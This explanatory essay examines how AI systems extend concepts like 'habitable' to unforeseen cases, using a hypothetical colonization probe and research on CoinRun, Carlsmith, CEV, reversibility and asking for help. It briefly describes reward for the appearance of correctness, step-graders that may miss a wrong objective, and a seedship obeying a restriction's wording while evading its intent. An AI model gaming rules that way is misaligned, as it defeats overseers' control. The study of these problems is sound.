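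*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, suggests that people who rate a language model's answers may reward the appearance of being correct instead of success at the task. Over a long task, even a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many actions before anyone notices. One proposed defence uses a second model to grade each step. The survey notes that the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that such a grader would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective throughout.

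Greater capability won't necessarily fix a wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper on getting an AI system to report what it knows, cites a proof that an agent which performs well under many changes to its environment must have learned how that environment works. The proof takes the agent's goal as given. The paper shows that if two goals would produce the same behaviour throughout training, the agent may learn the wrong one. A probe that misjudges a planet's weather will sooner or later see a forecast fail, but its observations of the planet won't reveal that it has the wrong goal.

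### Extending a concept after it breaks up

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed that machines should learn to notice when a concept stops fitting and then extend it sensibly. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short introduction he co-wrote, uses the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always went together. A police robot with that definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons. "Model splintering" is Armstrong's term for what happens when features that used to occur together stop doing so, and a label based on them no longer fits. "Concept extrapolation" is extending the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible, as doctors did when they adopted brain death.

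In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, Armstrong compares this to physicists giving up the ether, the substance they had thought light travelled through. Their earlier results didn't all become wrong, but physicists had to fit them into a new framework.

The planet where everyone sleeps through the winter would splinter "habitable" in the same way. Armstrong's distinctive claim is that a machine can learn to handle such cases, and he has tested this claim on the video game CoinRun.

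Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no reward. Their algorithm compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate rewards, in effect one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A "prudent" agent then maximized the average of the two. In another version, a person looked at a typical image of success for each candidate and chose one, and the agent trained on that reward and played 50,000 new levels.

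| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mixture of moving and jumping right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Average of both candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| One candidate, chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The paper's claim that this solves the CoinRun challenge without any new reward information seems too strong. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and it depended on a person's choice between the two candidates, which is information about the reward. The agent without that help gained about six percentage points over standard training. The researchers also tested their own company's proprietary algorithm, and in a single game. Still, the algorithm found the right goal without anyone telling it what to look for, which is what a probe would need to do.

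Averaging worked partly because the two goals hardly conflict in CoinRun, where an agent can collect the coin and then carry on to the end. But a probe can't both settle on the sleeping planet and avoid it. Averaging also made the probe indifferent to the blue clay, so it is prudent only when one plan can do reasonably well on every candidate goal.

*Reward splintering for AI design* suggests using people's preferences about how to extend their own values, such as a preference for consistency, simplicity and analogies with other values. If these still leave several answers, it recommends a conservative mixture of them. For a Founder probe, that could mean choosing a site that qualifies under every reading of "habitable", if one is within reach.

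### A machine that already knows the word

The agents in these experiments began with no idea what a coin was, whereas a language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing and can discuss whether a lava tube or a poisoned valley is habitable much as an educated person would. An optimist can therefore argue that much of the difficulty is specific to older, simpler machines. If a model applies "habitable" as people do in familiar cases, it has probably learned many of the reasons behind the word and may extend it to new cases as people would.

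A language model would supply the sensible starting beliefs about new things that inverse reward design lacks. It can tell that people want to avoid poison and rarely care about the colour of rocks. Suppose it assigns a 95% chance that the poison's weight is −10 and a 5% chance that it is 0. The average is −9.5, so even a probe that maximizes expected value stays away. For dark rock, suppose it assigns a 98% chance to a weight of 0 and 1% each to −10 and +10. The average is now 0, and the probe can build there. A worst-case planner would often still refuse, because if it draws 100 possible goals, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the −10. Designers with good prior beliefs would therefore want a planner that is less cautious than this.

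In a survey of the philosophical debate about language models, Millière (2026) reports that some researchers credit them with human-like linguistic and cognitive capacities, while others see shallow pattern matching. Either kind of system could give the usual answer about a lava tube. The difference would be more likely to show on a planet unlike any in the training text.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes philosophy as partly a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. He distinguishes the ability to extend them as people would from the disposition to do so. He expects advanced systems to gain the ability eventually through general progress. The disposition worries him more, because a machine could predict exactly how its designers would extend "habitable" and still act on some other standard. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which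 makes language models, but writes in a personal capacity.

In the previous essay in the series, Carlsmith gives a reason to hope that the gap is smaller than it sounds. Evolution could not have made people want to maximize genetic fitness itself, because for most of history nobody had the concept. AI systems acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, so later training can draw on them. He adds that fairly simple methods have produced good behaviour that often carries over to new situations. But he also thinks it quite plausible that a full understanding of current systems would show their motives to be strange.

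### How closely must its motives match ours?

Carlsmith's essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that powerful AI systems will have alien motives with catastrophic results. He accepts that a system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible would leave a world with almost nothing people value, but he doesn't think anyone should build one. He wants systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks such systems can tolerate more error. An image classifier, for example, can make some mistakes no human would make and still be reliable enough to use.

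How far a system's concept can safely differ from ours depends partly on how the system uses it. Yudkowsky has argued that a machine trying to maximize the number of paperclips would end up making borderline objects that it counts as paperclips and we don't. Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand the optimization the system actually applies to it. A probe that searches thousands of planets for the most habitable one is likely to find odd cases, as Goodhart's law suggests. If it instead takes the first site that anyone would plainly call habitable, its concept can differ from ours in borderline cases without doing harm. The probe doesn't have that option if the only planet within reach is the sleeping one.

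Carlsmith would also have the system check whether each action follows the instructions, instead of trying to maximize instruction-following. He grants that this is harder when the instruction demands a distant result, as "establish a settlement" does. A system that strongly pursues the result may get around a restriction while obeying its wording. For example, a seedship forbidden to thaw embryos at a doubtful site might grow new ones from stored genetic data.

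Two of Carlsmith's other reassurances don't fit a Founder probe well. He says that a system unsure about a philosophical question can often ask, but a probe may have to decide before an answer arrives. He also says that borderline cases often matter less. If you value life and find a self-replicating computer pattern that might count as alive, the features that make it doubtful may also give you less reason to care. On the sleeping planet, though, the doubt is about how real children would spend a quarter of their lives. Carlsmith includes early decisions about space colonization among the cases where a wrong answer could become permanent, and he would prefer to leave some of them until better AI systems can help.

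People may also disagree about new cases, even after careful thought. Carlsmith doubts that there is always an objectively correct way to extend a concept, and gives the example of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People with different values will answer differently, and so may people who share values but extend them differently. He compares asking whose philosophy a machine should follow to asking whose goals it should serve. Suppose 60% of a probe's designers would accept the sleeping planet on reflection and 40% would not. A language model that knew them perfectly could report those numbers, but the probe still could not reach a verdict unless somebody had decided before launch how to combine the designers' answers.

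## Waiting, asking home and avoiding irreversible steps

Designers who can't decide every hard case before launch could tell the probe not to decide the ones left open on its own. It could instead send a question home, consult judges it has brought along, work out what people would want if they were better informed, or avoid steps it can't undo.

A probe at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun at 4.2 light years, would have to wait about 8.5 years for the answer to a question it sent home. If the probe's machines build more machines, doubling their number every year, there will be about 360 times as many by then. They could already have dammed the rivers and mined the hills of the site the question was about.

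The designers therefore need a separate rule for what the probe may do while it waits. Half the machines would be built in the final year, so stopping a year before the answer was due would leave about half as much to undo. If the probe were limited to ten times its original machinery, it would have to stop building after just over three years.

### When an answer is worth the wait

Suppose a site is suitable with probability 0.9, success is worth 100, and an irreversible failure costs 2,000. Settling at once has an expected value of

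$$0.9\times100-0.1\times2000=-110$$

Settling has a negative expected value and leaving the site alone is worth 0, so the probe should leave it alone. If the probe could first find out whether the site was suitable, at a loss of 5, it would settle only on a suitable site, and the expected value would be $0.9\times100-5=85$. Without further information, it should settle only if the chance of success is above about 95%.

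Real answers can be wrong. If an answer is right with probability $a$, whether or not the site is suitable, following it is worth

$$V(a)=90a-200(1-a)=290a-200$$

before the cost of asking. That is 61 for an answer that is right 90% of the time, 32 at 80% and only 3 at 70%. At a cost of 5, the probe shouldn't bother to consult an adviser who is right 70% of the time.

Waiting can also do more harm each year as equipment and embryos age. Suppose the loss is 1 in the first year and each later year's loss is double the previous year's, so that the total loss after $t$ years is $2^t-1$. The loss from waiting 8.5 years is then about 361, four times what even a perfect answer is worth. A local trial that is right 80% of the time takes four years, so the loss is 15 and the net gain is 17. The probe should run the trial, even if Earth would give a better answer.

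In these figures, leaving the site has a value of 0. If the embryos would soon die without a site, the designers might instead value leaving at −150. Settling at once, at −110, would then be better than leaving if there were no time for a trial.

An answer also loses value if the probe keeps building on a guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, write $C(t)$ for the share of an agent's actions up to time $t$ that depend on the missing information. If those actions can't be undone, the value of the information is at most

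$$VOI(t)\leq VOI(0)\,(1-C(t))$$

If 60% of the probe's work depended on its guess, a perfect answer worth 90 at the start would be worth at most 36.

One paper tested when missing information is useful to AI agents by leaving something out of 84 software and office tasks and telling the agents what it was partway through. In one set of tasks, agents that learned their real goal after 10% of the work had a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, compared with 40% for agents that never learned it. After 70% of the work, learning the goal no longer helped. According to the paper's abstract, any kind of information does more harm than good after the midpoint, but the results include an exception. In code repair, agents that learned about a missing constraint after 90% of the work still did better than those that never did, by 68% to 56%.

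### Asking the people at home

The people who answered a question sent to Earth could use whatever had been learned since the launch. But they might not be the designers, because the voyage takes about 85 years at 5% of the speed of light. The definition of "habitable" can change in less time than that, as the calculated outer limit of the habitable zone did between 1993 and 2013.

People on Earth would also know only what the probe sent them. If it described the sleeping planet's mild weather and breathable air but left out the winter, they would probably approve the site.

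*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates how much AI agents would gain from answers to their questions. Answers raised the estimated success rate by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear, but they did little to stop agents from violating constraints. Similarly, a probe that asks home might learn which kind of settlement to build and still break the rules for building it.

### Taking the judges along

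In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that institutions run by advanced AI could pursue the same goal for millions of years. For a complex goal, they tentatively favour a central interpreter that other systems consult when they meet something new, as far as the speed of light allows. For a distant probe, the signal delay is a reason to put the interpreter on board.

Living judges would need much of the life support that makes world ships expensive, and their views could change on the way. Someone who grew up on the ship might find a sealed dome more natural than an open sky. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing minds digitally instead. These could be emulations of human brains, or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the people whose goal they would interpret. Written instructions hold much less information than a stored mind,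 and readers can't always ask the writers about new cases, just as nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology.

Keeping the data intact is easier than keeping the judgments stable. If each of three copies of a bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Five copies reduce that to about 0.001%. But even a perfectly stored judge can reach different judgments as it learns, and an ontological crisis can shift the concepts in which its goal is written.

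Finnveden and colleagues would therefore start a fresh copy of the judge for each hard case. The copy hasn't drifted during the voyage, but it has no information about the planet, so it depends on the probe's briefing. To reduce that dependence, they would brief several copies differently, present the evidence in different orders, and let the copies discuss the results. Less-informed copies could also check whether a better-informed one had abandoned the original goal, but this check could easily go wrong because a short summary can make a good decision sound terrible.

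More copies don't necessarily make the verdict more reliable. If nine judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 98% of the time. Nine copies that all make the same mistakes are still right only 80% of the time.

If the judges can't agree, Finnveden and colleagues suggest choosing an option that is "suboptimal but definitely non-catastrophic". An institution could also avoid dilemmas by halting technological change or refusing to explore certain ideas. A probe can't do that because its mission is to go somewhere new. It may also have no option that is definitely safe. Finnveden and colleagues also warn that repeatedly resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems.

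### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applies the idea of extrapolated volition to humanity as a whole. He proposes that a powerful AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we would like to be, and had developed further together. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, which is what he means by "coherent".

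Yudkowsky uses three informal measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, "muddle" is how much a person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. The designers would reject the poisonous site as soon as they learned of the poison, so the distance is short. On the sleeping planet, small differences in how people thought about the question might lead to different answers, so the spread could be large.

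He also says that when people disagree, a strong, clear preference held by 10% could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, and that it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If 40% of the designers firmly opposed living on the sleeping planet, their objection might block the settlement. But refusing the site could mean losing the embryos, so the probe would still need to determine which outcome the objectors wanted to prevent.

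When the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, Yudkowsky's AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down safely. For a probe, this means asking home or waiting, so the hardest cases are left to the methods that extrapolation was supposed to replace. The extrapolation also can't use facts the probe lacks. If the probe's instruments missed a poison, its model of better-informed people would leave it out too.

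According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the main objections are that such a system would be hard to build and that people's values may never converge. The article adds that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

### Steps that can be undone

Designers could let the probe act freely as long as it could reverse everything it did. The probe would not need to recognize hard cases, because the rule would apply to every step. But it would have to apply another term, "reversible", on a planet its designers had never seen.

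*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines reversibility for software agents that change files, databases and public information. An agent can restore the earlier state exactly only if it has a full record of that state, can put it back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. People disagreed about what counts as reversible even for ordinary software. When Sufi, assisted by AI, rated 148 software tools in the paper's review, only 75 of the ratings matched the draft labels. Waghmare and Sufi don't treat this as a measure of accuracy, partly because some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change.

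A probe would struggle to meet the first condition, because it can't keep a full record of a planet. It might heat a cave for a month, let it cool, and find that every reading had returned to normal, even though the heat had killed native microbes its instruments couldn't detect. Omitting a variable can make a step look reversible, just as it can make a site look habitable.

Returning everything to its original state can also do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent created a database table and somebody else later added a row. Deleting the table made the database look as it had before but destroyed the new row. On the planet, draining a reservoir might restore the valley but kill everything that had come to live in the water. Once an embryo has become a child, the probe has no acceptable way to restore the earlier state.

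*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's beliefs, which it can always roll back, from the state of the world, which it can roll back only in part. The paper treats elapsed time as unrecoverable and leaves it out of its model. For a probe carrying ageing embryos, time may be the largest loss, and a strict ban on irreversible steps would then forbid waiting as well as acting.

If the designers allow small risks, these add up over many steps. If each of 1,000 independent steps has a 99.9% chance of being reversible, the chance that all of them are reversible is only 37%. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that the order of the steps also matters, because an early irreversible step can limit later corrections.

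| Arrangement | Can the judges' concepts change? | What can they see? | Where does "reversible" matter? | Must the probe notice the hard case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking home | Yes, between launch and answer | What the probe sends | In the rule for waiting | Yes, or it won't ask |
| Carried judges | Yes, on the voyage or through a briefing | What the probe shows them | In choosing a safe fallback | Yes, unless they review everything |
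| Extrapolated volition | Yes, by design | What the probe knows | In keeping options open | Partly; large spread is a warning |
| Reversible steps only | Yes, if the probe revises its model | What the probe records | In every decision | No, but it must notice irreversible steps |

### Noticing that a case is unforeseen

Machine-learning researchers call inputs from a different source than the training data "out-of-distribution". Many methods for detecting them check whether a classifier has low confidence in its prediction, or whether its internal description of an input is unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither check shows where an input came from. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane as one of them with high confidence, because it never had to learn what distinguishes animals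 from aircraft.

In a test of 14 image models, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, methods based on the models' uncertainty missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average. If a probe did no better, and 5 of its 100 decisions were unforeseen, it would raise about five false alarms, catch two of the unforeseen cases and miss three. Larger models did better but still made errors.

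Adding an "anything else" category helps only with new things that resemble the category's training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" category, but had trouble with hamsters and mice. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging study, in which language models detected unfamiliar text effectively without extra training.

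A site can also be unfamiliar without being a hard case, as the one with dark rock was. The probe has to notice the differences that affect whether "habitable" applies.

Agents also have to act on their doubts. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives them tasks with missing or contradictory information, problems they can discover only by starting work. Some agents were confidently wrong and never noticed a gap. Others noticed their uncertainty but made the mistake anyway, or asked vague questions. Training improved one model's judgment about when to ask, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of task.

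Gulati and colleagues studied 300 sessions in which agents were free to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the work and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first 50% of the way through, much too late for questions about the goal. Newer models have replaced these, so the rates may be out of date.

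Such mistakes by today's agents usually do little lasting harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with its models, including the coding agent Claude Code. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that most actions were low-risk and reversible, and that on complex tasks Claude Code paused to ask more often than people interrupted it.

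*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically what safe asking would require when mistakes are permanent. In its opening example, an agent faces two untried actions, one bringing high rewards for ever and the other low, and can't learn which is which without risking the bad one. The agent is then given a mentor who can show it what to do before it acts. It follows its own judgment in situations close to ones it has already asked about, and asks in the rest. Over a long enough run, its average reward approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

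That share can fall slowly. In the part of their proof that deals with avoiding catastrophe, the limit on questions over $T$ steps grows roughly as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

where $n$ is the number of quantities that describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would allow about 32,000 questions if $n=1$ and more than 500,000 if $n=10$. Judges on board might handle that many, but a probe at Proxima Centauri that had to wait for each answer before asking again could get only about a dozen answers in a century.

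The guarantee also assumes that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and that the agent can measure similarity well enough to recognize the exceptions. In spring, every reading on the sleeping planet might be close to those from places the designers had called habitable. If the probe didn't include the season in its comparison, it would treat the planet as familiar and start thawing embryos without asking anyone.
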